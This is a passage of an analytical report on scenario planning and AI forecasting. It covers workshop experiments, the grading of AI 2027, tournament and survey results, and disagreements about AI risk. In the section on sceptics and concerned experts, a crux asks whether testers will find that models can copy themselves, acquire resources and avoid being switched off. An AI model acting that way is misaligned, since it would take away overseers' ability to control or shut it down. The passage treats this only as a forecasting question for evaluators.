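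The scores are opinions, and a confident speaker can easily sway them. In the freight workshops, each expert divided 100 points among the proposed investments according to how useful they would be in one scenario, and vetoed one to three that would be wasteful in it. They voted with poker chips, explained their reasons and could then change their votes. The groups later looked for *robust* investments, which were useful in most scenarios and wasteful in none, and *contingent* ones, whose value depended on the scenario.

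The last step is to name signs that would show which future is unfolding. For the institute, two signs might be how many developers are within six months of the leader, and whether anyone can download a model as capable as the previous year's best. The ministry can turn each sign into a question with a deadline and assign it a probability. It also has to check that the sign would come early enough to act on. If expanding the institute takes two years, the first serious accident would be too late a signal to start.

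### What experiments have found

Organisations have used scenarios for about seventy years, but researchers have rarely tested whether they help. Frith and Tapinos (2020) criticise researchers for claiming that scenario planning is effective but seldom showing how a given step leads to a given result. There are at least 23 distinct ways to build scenarios, and few have been tested.

Phadnis and colleagues reviewed the field and found only three experiments on managers' judgement, all with students. In one, MBA students gave wider ranges around their business forecasts after using scenarios, which suggests less overconfidence, but there was no control group. In another, psychology undergraduates forecast quantities such as Chicago's murder rate over five decades, and those who read scenarios became more confident than a control group.

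The third experiment is more encouraging. Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested 252 graduate management students. Scenario planning reduced the framing bias, which is the tendency to choose differently depending on whether someone describes the same facts as a gain or a loss. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. But the students rated that quality themselves, and people who have just done an elaborate exercise may feel that they decided well.

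In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis and colleagues tested people who make such decisions for a living. Before each one-day workshop, the experts said which investments an agency should make for the next 30 years. In the morning they worked through a single scenario in groups, and after lunch they compared results across three or four scenarios. The table compares their answers before the workshop with their answers at the end of the day.

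| Host | Answers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| State transport department | 343, on 16 investments | 55% of answers changed, with no significant shift in overall confidence |
| Ocean port | 285, on 15 investments | 69% changed, while average confidence went from 81.1% to 81.4% |
| Federal transport agency | 351, from 27 experts on 13 types of infrastructure | Support for the least flexible strategy fell from 65% to 50% |

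The large shares of changed answers prove little on their own. People often move a step on a scale when they answer the same question again days later, so without a control group nobody can tell how much of the change came from the scenarios.

The direction of the changes is more informative. At the port, the experts answered the questions again after the morning session. Of the changed answers about investments that a group had found useful in its scenario, 63 percent became more favourable, compared with 47 percent of all changed answers. For investments that a group had found wasteful, 69 percent became less favourable, compared with 53 percent of all changed answers. The measure is partly circular, because the experts' own votes determined which investments counted as useful. But the result fits common sense and suggests that people who study a single future come to favour whatever suits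 it.

Experts who began with the highest confidence changed about 36 percent of their answers after the morning session, while the others changed more than 70 percent. A scenario exercise may therefore have the least effect on the officials who most need to reconsider.

The shift towards flexibility at the federal agency is the result that best supports scenario planning. The statistical test overstates the strength of the evidence because it treats 351 answers from 27 people as independent. The experts also discussed in the afternoon which investments would hold up in every scenario, and this may have taught them what answer to give. Flexibility also has a cost, and half the answers still favoured the least flexible strategy, perhaps because the experts thought that American roads and ports needed repair whatever happened.

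### How scenarios can inflate probabilities

*Expert Political Judgment*, by Tetlock, reported that a scenario exercise led experts to raise their probabilities for events that did not happen. Econlib (2006) describes the exercise, in which experts imagined how Canada might break up, first with Quebec leaving and then with other provinces leaving too. The most affected were specialists in the subject whom Tetlock calls "foxes", people who draw on many ideas and take alternatives seriously. "Hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big theory, dismissed the odd possibilities and avoided the mistake. Tetlock's explanation is that once the plots become vivid, it is "increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus".

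Some experts gave mutually exclusive futures probabilities that added up to more than 100 percent. For example, an adviser might give a 30 percent chance that a country will license AI developers by 2035 and a 70 percent chance that it won't. A facilitator then describes four routes to licensing: a major accident, a change of government, a treaty, and a request from the large firms themselves. The adviser gives each route 15 percent, which seems modest with that story in mind. The four routes add up to 60 percent, and with the 70 percent for no licensing, the total is 130 percent.

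Dividing everything by 1.3 brings the total back to 100 percent, but it puts licensing at 46 percent, well above the adviser's original 30 percent. It is better to settle the overall figure first and then split it among the routes. The Good Judgment Project's scenario training taught forecasters to avoid totals above 100 percent.

Detail can also make a story seem more likely than it is. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones have occurred, the probability of the whole story is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. But each step supplies a cause for the next, and readers tend to judge a story by how well it holds together.

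A higher probability after an exercise is not always a mistake. The adviser may have forgotten about treaties, in which case 30 percent was too low. The fact that one country stayed together doesn't prove that the experts' higher probabilities were wrong. But if the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes add up to more than one, there is an error no matter what happens.

### Sets of futures and one dated story

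CFG's scenarios, like the UK government's AI scenarios for 2030 and the OECD's trajectories for AI to 2030, are a set of contrasting futures without probabilities, which is a common kind of AI scenario. CFG reports that the UK scenarios combined factors in much the same way as its own. It considered giving likelihoods but decided that readers should concentrate on the decisions that lead to each future. Comments from 20 outside experts influenced the contents of CFG's scenarios. For example, the team responded by giving its arms-race story two endings, one with open conflict and one with a long standoff.

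In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote a single detailed story, starting in 2025, in which AI automates coding and then AI research and becomes superhuman during 2027. They wrote it one period at a time, scrapped the result and started again. The story has two endings, but they said their goal was "predictive accuracy", and they included many figures that others could check.

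The date in the title of *AI 2027* has caused a lot of confusion. It was the authors' *modal* year, the single most likely one, and their medians were later. Suppose someone gives 2027 a 20 percent chance, 2028 and 2029 15 percent each, and later years the remaining 50 percent. Then 2027 is the most likely year, but it still has an 80 percent chance of being wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by one of the co-authors, suggests reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario. On that reading, events had about a 20 percent chance of moving at least as quickly.

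### Grading AI 2027

In early 2026 the forecasters checked the scenario's figures for 2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each figure a multiplier for the pace of progress, where 1 means as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. The multipliers varied a good deal.

| Measure | In AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
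| Leading company's annual rate of revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |
| 80% task time horizon | A rising curve | 1.04 or 0.66 times as fast |

The last row has two figures because the curve the forecasters originally published contained an error. METR's measurements rose as fast as a central curve from the forecasters' model but only two-thirds as fast as the published one.

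The forecasters averaged within categories and then across them, which gave an overall figure of 58 to 66 percent, or roughly 65. Treating the 15 predictions separately gave a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, where growth was mostly on pace. The forecasters did not want that subject to dominate because, they argued, there is more uncertainty about what a given amount of computing power can achieve. That is a sensible reason, but the choice changes the overall figure by 10 to 25 points, and it would have been more convincing if they had fixed the weights before the results came in.

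They then used the figure to adjust the story's dates. The story was published in April 2025, and its rapid takeoff starts 21 months later, in January 2027. At 65 percent of the pace, those 21 months become about 32, which moves the start of the takeoff to late 2027 and its end from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff pushed the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. This is trend extrapolation from less than a year of data, and it assumes that measures which moved at very different speeds will all move at the same speed from now on.

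In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put progress at 70 to 90 percent of the story's pace, up from 65 percent. The rise doesn't prove that AI sped up, because they had also dropped the older predictions about benchmarks and computing power and split one estimate in two. They found that the story's account of coding automation in early 2026 had held up very well, but its account of mid-2026, in which China's government combines the country's AI projects, had not. The worst miss was on public attention to AI, although they wondered whether they had chosen a poor survey to measure it.

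By November, real progress had moved ahead of the story on one measure. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was already speeding up AI progress by an amount that the story reached five months later. Their calculation depends on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which outsiders can't fully check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of that evidence has several plausible interpretations.

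The story's political events are even harder to grade. In its May 2027 section, "AI safety sympathizers" lose influence or their jobs inside the leading project. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, compared this with President Trump's 2026 order that federal agencies stop using Anthropic's Claude, and considered the political logic similar. The events have some resemblance, but a strict judge would call them different because the order came a year earlier than the story's dismissals and targeted a whole company. The AI Futures Project's verdict that most of its qualitative predictions for 2025 were on pace also depends on the judge, and the forecasters were judging their own predictions. They did acknowledge that some of these had been easy, and that the top US developer's lead was zero to two months instead of the three to nine they had written.

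A single scenario is not a good basis for choosing a policy, even if it earns a perfect grade. In the freight workshops, experts who had studied one scenario tended to move towards the investments that suited it. An official who has read only AI 2027 may likewise favour the licensing authority, which works best when progress is fast and few developers lead.

### What a look back at a set can prove

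A set of scenarios doesn't give a single path to compare with events, so the usual check is whether events stayed within its range. Emissions scenarios are well suited to this because they contain yearly quantities. In the early 2000s, global carbon dioxide emissions grew faster than in even the most fossil-fuel-intensive scenario the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, had developed in the late 1990s. Growth then slowed in the 2010s. The whole set might therefore have seemed too optimistic in 2005, but little would have seemed wrong with it in 2020.

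Comparing a set of scenarios with later events can prove that the set was too narrow, at least for a time, but it can't prove that the set was good, because the closest scenario may have matched events for the wrong reasons.

CFG's figures for computing power allow a small check of this kind. CFG put the largest training run of 2024 at 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations, based on an estimate for Grok 3. Its five groups of scenarios started with growth rates of 2.5 to 3.5 times a year, which implies a largest run of 1.2 to 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations in 2025. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that no leading company did a training run in 2025 substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released that February. If that is right and GPT-4.5 was about the size of Grok 3, the largest run of 2025 was smaller than all five groups implied, including the one CFG called "Plateau".

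The AI Futures Project stresses that its guess is very uncertain, and CFG says the differences between its scenarios matter more than any single number. But the range is a problem for a government that used the scenarios to test a rule based on training compute, because none of them includes a period when training runs stop growing while AI keeps improving.

### Evidence that scenarios prepare people

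People who write scenarios often answer such criticism by saying that scenarios are meant to prepare people, not to predict. The standard example is the oil company Shell, which began using scenarios in the late 1960s and responded well when oil prices jumped in 1973. Its success made the method popular, and by 1981, 38 percent of Fortune 1000 companies reported using it. But Shell is a single case, and people remember it because it went well. A later study found that companies that used scenarios grew faster and were more profitable, but successful companies may have more time and money for planning.

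*Overcoming strategic persistence*, a laboratory study, offers more direct support. Players in a business simulation with several rounds had to change their strategy to succeed. Analysing several scenarios helped them abandon a strategy that had stopped working, apparently by making them believe in a new one. The benefit depended on their earlier performance. A ministry wants its list of signs to have a similar effect, although a player has much less to lose by changing course than a minister who has defended a law in parliament.

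If preparation is the purpose, researchers should measure how people respond when conditions change. A government could have half its departments, chosen at random, work through a set of AI scenarios this year and the other half next year. If something unexpected happened in between, such as a sudden jump in what freely available models could do, researchers could compare how long each department took to notice, and whether it had a plan and used it. Phadnis and colleagues also want to know how long an exercise's effect lasts once managers return to their ordinary work. That matters a great deal for an exercise about 2040, because most of the officials who took part will have left their jobs by then.

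The comparison group should also do something useful. For example, each department could spend an hour listing ways its plan could fail. If that prepares officials just as well, the ministry doesn't need eight months of scenario writing.

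## Testing the methods on AI forecasts that have come due

Few of the records described so far concern AI. Since 2021, several groups have made forecasts about AI with specific dates, and enough of these have resolved to check whether the general lessons apply to AI.

### The 2022 tournament

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions on AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and tried to change each other's minds. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results for the first 38 questions to resolve.

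Four of the 38 concerned how well AI would do on hard tests. The table shows the probability each group gave to the result AI later achieved.

| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
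| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If these are the chances of a result at least as good as the real one, an unbiased group would average about 50 percent over many tests, because half the results would land above the middle of its forecasts. Neither group's average was close to 50 percent.

These four results are a weak test, though, because they share a cause. Language models improved at algebra and reading comprehension together. If the correlation between the questions was 0.5, the four count as only 1.6 independent results by the formula given earlier.

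The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt got a similar result from a contest that ran from 2021 to 2023, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, and superforecasters on the platform Hypermind were the furthest off. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt himself were the best calibrated. But like the earlier test, the contest used the MATH benchmark and covered some of the same years, so the two results are only partly independent.

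Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple rules, "no change" and "the trend continues". Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that these medians beat "no change" and no evidence that they beat "the trend continues".

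Forecasting "no change" did well because many of the 38 questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, so its success does not show that it is a good rule for AI. AI benchmark scores rose by more than either group expected, so "no change" must have been less accurate on those questions than both groups' forecasts.

Both groups overestimated progress on climate technology, the opposite of their error on AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and experts 60 times as much. The experts were closer than the superforecasters on AI but further off on climate technology, as they would be if they were more optimistic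 about technology in general. Their better AI forecasts are therefore not strong evidence that they understood AI better.

### Forecasts for 2025

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey in which the website AI Digest and the AI Futures Project asked for forecasts of a single year. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people answered, most of whom came through social media and AI Digest's newsletter. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the group was inclined to expect fast progress.

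Epoch AI published the results. The last column shows how many of the respondents' own 80 percent ranges contained the outcome. If the ranges were well calibrated, about 80 percent of them would.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Figure shown to respondents | Median forecast | Outcome | Ranges containing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
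| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

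Taken together, about 81 percent of the ranges on benchmarks contained the outcome, against 65 percent of those on revenue and public concern.

The benchmark medians make the forecasts look better than they were. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model with a FrontierMath score of about 24 percent, up from 2 percent. People who had already answered gave a median below 24 percent for the end of 2025, so their forecast failed within weeks. About two-thirds of respondents happened to answer after the announcement, and their forecasts were somewhat too high. The two errors offset each other, so the combined median of 40 percent was almost exactly right.

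Outdated starting figures explain part of the two worst underestimates. The organisers told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35 percent, although a US government institute had already measured 45 percent. The starting revenue figure of $4.7 billion relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple, which gives at most $19.2 billion even from the correct starting figure, but it grew 4.8-fold. Trend extrapolation failed here over one year, on a quantity that companies and journalists follow closely.

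For public concern, by contrast, a forecast of "no change" would have been much more accurate than the median forecast, since the share rose only from about 0.4 to 0.6 percent.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models are. The median respondent put the probability of an increase at 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for autonomy, and 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The forecasts' average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50 percent each time, though three questions are too few to show much.

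The ratings are more useful as a warning about how forecasting questions get resolved. In April 2025 OpenAI rewrote the framework behind them and dropped a fourth category, persuasion. A month later, Binksmith and colleagues expected that they would not be able to resolve the question on biological and similar risks either. Epoch eventually resolved it as "yes" because GPT-5.2 seemed to meet the old criterion. An official who ties a question to a company's internal scale should write down in advance how the question will be resolved if the company changes the scale.

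The organisers repeated the exercise for 2026 (AI Futures Project, *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*). The new survey closed on 25 January and covers benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI helps its users. The forecasts come due at the end of December, so they have not been scored yet.

### The expert panel's first results

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel began its monthly surveys in June 2025 with 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists and staff of AI companies. Almost all its published forecasts are for 2026 or later, but several already look doubtful.

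Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel to forecast the longest 80 percent task time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

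The median expert's forecast of growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by 31 December implies a doubling time of about seven months, which matches METR's original estimate. METR's more recent estimate of 129 days would have given a forecast of about 5.9 hours, assuming that the 80 percent measure grows as fast as the 50 percent one.

The gap looks even larger on coding, but it rests on only a few problems. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. According to a reader's comment on the post, the set had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five where the previous leaders had each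 solved one. GPT-5.2 therefore reached the score expected for 2030 by solving about three more problems than the panel expected for 2026.

Two more forecasts for 2030 look low. In the summer of 2025, when the best FrontierMath score was 19 percent, the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* expected 75 percent by 2030. The best score reached 40.7 percent by December 2025, so almost 40 percent of the expected rise happened in about half a year. The median expert also expected private investment in AI to reach $260 billion a year by 2030, up from $130 billion in 2024. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts it at $344.7 billion in 2025, according to a summary by Digital Applied (2026). This comparison is rough because the panel used a series from Our World in Data that may count investment differently.

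These cases can't show how often the panel is wrong. A forecast for 2030 that is too low can be proved wrong in 2026 if the real figure has already passed it, but one that is too high can't be proved wrong until 2030. Anyone who checks the panel's long-term forecasts now will therefore find mostly underestimates, even if the panel has no bias. For example, the median expert expected driverless cars to provide 7.3 percent of US ride-hailing trips in 2027. If that is far too high, nobody can confirm it before 2028. A fair check would include only questions whose deadlines have passed.

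### The Millennium Prize question

The panel's best-known forecast needs the same care. In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The median expert's answers were 10 percent by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040, according to the institute's *Wave 2* (2025). Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, on 8 September 2026.

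If the yearly chance were constant, each of the three answers would imply 4 to 6 percent a year, yet AI solved a problem within about twelve months. The miss is less bad than it looks, because the question had a condition that made the early dates nearly impossible. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster Dan Mayland, who also works on the panel, explains that "solved" meant recognized by the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes. Clay waits at least two years after a solution appears in a qualifying outlet. It waited seven years for the Poincaré conjecture, the one problem that mathematicians had solved before.

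So Clay can't recognise the Navier–Stokes solution before September 2028, and the 2027 question will almost certainly resolve "no". The panel's median of 10 percent will then get a Brier score of 0.01, which will make the panel look accurate even though it underestimated AI. If Clay accepts the solution by the end of 2030, the median of 20 percent will get 0.64. The 2030 score will therefore partly depend on how fast Clay works.

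The 2040 forecast is the easiest to interpret, because the two-year wait matters little over 15 years. The median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would at least have helped to solve a problem by then. Experts disagreed widely: a quarter of them said 30 percent or below, and a quarter said 81 percent or above. People with high forecasts often cited Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. He was wrong about the company, and his date was only slightly early. People with low forecasts mostly ignored or dismissed his statement. Mayland gave it a lot of weight and put the chances at 2, 40 and 80 percent for the three dates, which will score better than the medians if Clay accepts the solution by 2030.

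Forecasts elsewhere depended heavily on the wording of the question. In November 2025, Metaculus users answering isinlor's (2020) *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* put the chance at 38 percent. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires that AI work alone and that a peer-reviewed journal publish the proof. Only 17 people made forecasts on it, and their median in mid-2026 was December 2035. A policy maker who saw only one of these forecasts could have formed a quite different view of the same piece of mathematics than one who saw only the other.

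### Surveys of AI researchers

Larger surveys ask researchers for dates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. In October 2023, they gave a 50 percent chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. The same question had given 2060 a year earlier, according to the journal version by Grace, Stein-Perlman and colleagues. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys. The first survey in the series, in 2016, had given 2061, so the date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022 and by 13 years between 2022 and 2023.

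The wording of the question changed the answers much more than the release of ChatGPT did. Grace and colleagues asked other respondents when machines could fully automate every *occupation*, and the 50 percent date was 2116, 69 years later than the 2047 date for every task. Since an occupation is made up of tasks, the two dates ought to be close. An official who quotes only 2047 makes researchers' opinions seem more settled than they are.

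Nobody can score either date for a long time, but some of the shorter-dated items are useful. In 2016, researchers gave AI a 50 percent chance of writing high-school essays better than people by 2026. ChatGPT and its successors were writing competent ones by 2023. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave AI at least a 50 percent chance of being able to build a website for processing payments from scratch by 2028, and the same for fine-tuning a language model by itself. Coding agents can already do both.

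Early arrivals don't show a bias on their own, because about half of the milestones would arrive early even if the median dates were unbiased. The proper test is to list every milestone with a 50 percent date up to 2028 and count how many have arrived by the end of that year. The researchers also gave a 10 percent chance to machines outperforming people at every task by 2027. If that doesn't happen, it will be almost no evidence about their judgement, because they already thought it unlikely.

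### Which way the errors lean

The best evidence on different kinds of question comes from an older Metaculus tournament, which had 111 questions about AI and prize money for accuracy. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 that had resolved by June 2023. He found no bias across all 69, but the crowd underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. Forecasts about two years ahead were no less accurate than those less than a year ahead, which agrees with the general evidence that accuracy falls slowly over this range. But overall accuracy was well below Metaculus's average for questions with numerical answers.

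The annual State of AI Report (2026) has graded 69 of its own one-year predictions as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Among the 59 made up to 2024, with half credit for partial hits, predictions about companies and products scored 75 percent, policy 67, research 63, and investment and geopolitics 38 each, though these last two categories had only four predictions apiece. The predictions had no probabilities attached, so these figures don't measure calibration, and the grading was not independent. Many of the misses came true after the one-year deadline, including a 2023 prediction that somebody would spend over $1 billion to train one model.

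| Kind of question | Scored forecasts | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| AI capability | 2022 tournament, 2025 survey, Prieto's questions | Mostly too low |
| Computing power, number of papers | Prieto's questions | Too high |
| Revenue and market values | Prieto's questions, 2025 survey | Slightly too high up to 2023, far too low for 2025 |
| Adoption by firms and workers | Very few | Unknown |
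| Public concern | One question in the 2025 survey | Too high |
| Regulation | Six graded predictions in the State of AI Report | Unknown |

The gaps in the table matter most to governments. Stanford HAI reports that more organisations are adopting AI, but none of these exercises has yet scored a good set of adoption forecasts. The panel's forecast that AI will assist 18 percent of US work hours does not come due until 2030. Epoch suspects that forecasters did worse on real-world effects because they had less good data to extrapolate from. That explanation would also apply to adoption and regulation.

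Public reaction is also hard to read from one survey question. The State of AI Report predicted in 2025 that local opposition to data centres would sway some American elections in 2026. It later scored this as a partial hit, because opponents of data centres had won primaries but the November elections had not yet been held. A forecaster could overestimate how many people call technology the country's top problem and underestimate how much anger in a few towns matters.

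Forecasts of AI capability probably do tend to be too low. The 2022 tournament and the 2025 survey contain nine questions about test results, and eight of the results were above the median forecast. If the errors were random and independent, eight or more would be above it only about 2 percent of the time. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reaches the same conclusion about the 18 months to October 2026. He finds that superforecasters underestimated progress the most and experts somewhat less, while only the heads of AI companies overestimated it, slightly. What the company heads expected within six months tended to take six to 18. Todd had argued in 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so this conclusion supports his earlier view, though he counts his own forecasts among those that were too slow.

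The 2 percent overstates the evidence, because the questions and the people overlap. Several tests concern mathematics, and two of the nine misses were tiny. The Forecasting Research Institute ran both the 2022 tournament and the expert panel, and most of the panel's superforecasters come from the same geopolitical tournament of the early 2010s. All the forecasts cover a few years in which language models improved very quickly, so it is fairest to treat them as perhaps two or three tests of whether people foresaw that improvement. In a decade of slower progress, the same forecasting habits might produce errors in the other direction.

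The general forecasting record is somewhat reassuring about the habits themselves. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on a study of about one million resolved questions from four platforms. Collective forecasts mostly matched how often events happened in the 12 subject areas, although some of the most consequential areas showed systematic bias. Superforecasters earned their reputation on world affairs, where a preference for "no change" works well because things usually stay as they are. That preference leads to poor forecasts of AI benchmarks.

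Raising every forecast about AI capability to correct for the lean is reasonable for older forecasts but riskier for new ones, because forecasters have noticed their errors too. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the panel's experts raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040, and its superforecasters raised theirs by about twice as much. In early 2026, superforecasters expected AI to beat them on ForecastBench by 2028 and the median expert said 2030, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). By July, AI systems had probably drawn level, as de Neufville notes, but had not clearly won. People who answered the 2025 survey after o3 overcorrected, and their FrontierMath forecasts were too high. It is safer to ask which trend a forecast implies, such as the panel's seven-month doubling time, and whether anyone has a reason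 to prefer that trend to the latest one.

Good scores on these questions also don't yet show whose forecasts of the distant future to trust. In the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about long-term risks. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected it later.

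## Splitting a distant question into nearer ones

No scored forecasting record covers some AI policy questions, such as whether an international agency will have the power to inspect AI developers by 2040. No such agency has ever existed. A foreign ministry that must decide now whether to fund the groundwork for one can still look for nearer events that would change its estimate. It can also pay forecasters to predict each other's answers, or make its commitments depend on a measurement instead of a date.

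### Choosing the near events that matter

Scenario planners already name signs that would show which scenario is unfolding. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* describes a proposal by Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock to turn such signs into clusters of forecasting questions. Most groups can list far more signs than they can track, so they need a way to choose which to track.

Suppose the ministry gives the agency a 20 percent chance by 2040. It puts the chance that the United States and China will agree on a shared safety test for AI models by the end of 2028 at 25 percent, and thinks an agreement would raise the agency's chance to 50 percent. The chance without an agreement then follows, because the two cases have to average out to 20 percent:

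(0.20 − 0.25 × 0.50) ÷ 0.75 = 0.10

By 2029 the estimate will have risen by 30 points or fallen by 10. The expected size of the change is 0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 10, or 15 points. The table compares this event with two others, whose numbers are also invented.

| Event by the end of 2028 | Chance | Agency by 2040 if it happens | Agency by 2040 if not | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and China agree on a shared test | 25% | 50% | 10% | 15 points |
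| An AI accident kills over 1,000 people | 2% | 60% | 19% | 1.6 points |
| The UN passes another resolution on AI | 90% | 21% | 11% | 1.8 points |

The accident would change the estimate most if it happened, but it is so unlikely that the ministry would learn very little by waiting for it. The ministry would also learn little from the resolution, which is almost certain. It can also use the arithmetic to catch impossible answers. An official who said that an agreement would raise the agency's chance to 90 percent would be wrong, because a quarter of 90 percent is already more than 20 percent.

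If the ministry's numbers are right, the expected Brier score of its 2040 forecast will fall from 0.16 today to 0.13 once the ministry knows whether there is an agreement. The near question would then remove about 19 percent of the uncertainty. Real near questions have removed much less.

### Sceptics and concerned experts

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. It brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were concerned about AI, and Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them.

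Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, the two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, but the sceptics' median estimate had risen only from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's had fallen only from 25 to 20 percent. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three credited growing attention to AI among policymakers and the public.

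The group and the researchers proposed about 250 *cruxes*, nearer events that would change people's estimates, and made forecasts on the most promising. The best crux for reducing disagreement was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The table shows the answers of one sceptic and one concerned participant, the pair for whom this crux had its median effect.

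| | Sceptic | Concerned participant | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that testers find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe by 2100, estimate in 2023 | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If testers find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Given a combined 22 percent chance that testers find these abilities, the expected gap is about 21.7 points. Rosenberg and colleagues, who measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, put the reduction at about 5 percent. Most of the reduction comes from the case where testers find nothing and the concerned participant becomes less concerned. If testers do find the abilities, the gap between the two people widens.

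The arithmetic also helps identify cruxes. If two people give a near event the same chance, learning whether it happens can't be expected to narrow the gap between their estimates of the distant event, because each expects their own estimate to stay the same on average. A crux must therefore be a near event they disagree about, but disagreement alone isn't enough. The median concerned participant gave an 80 percent chance that the US government would by 2030 require AI systems to be tested before deployment, and the median sceptic gave 10 percent. Learning the outcome would not have changed the median participant's estimate of catastrophe in either group.

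Some cruxes would make the disagreement worse. One was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would say by 2030 that they had halved their estimates of the risk. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6 percent, while most sceptics wouldn't change theirs. Sceptics cared more about whether superforecasters changed their minds.

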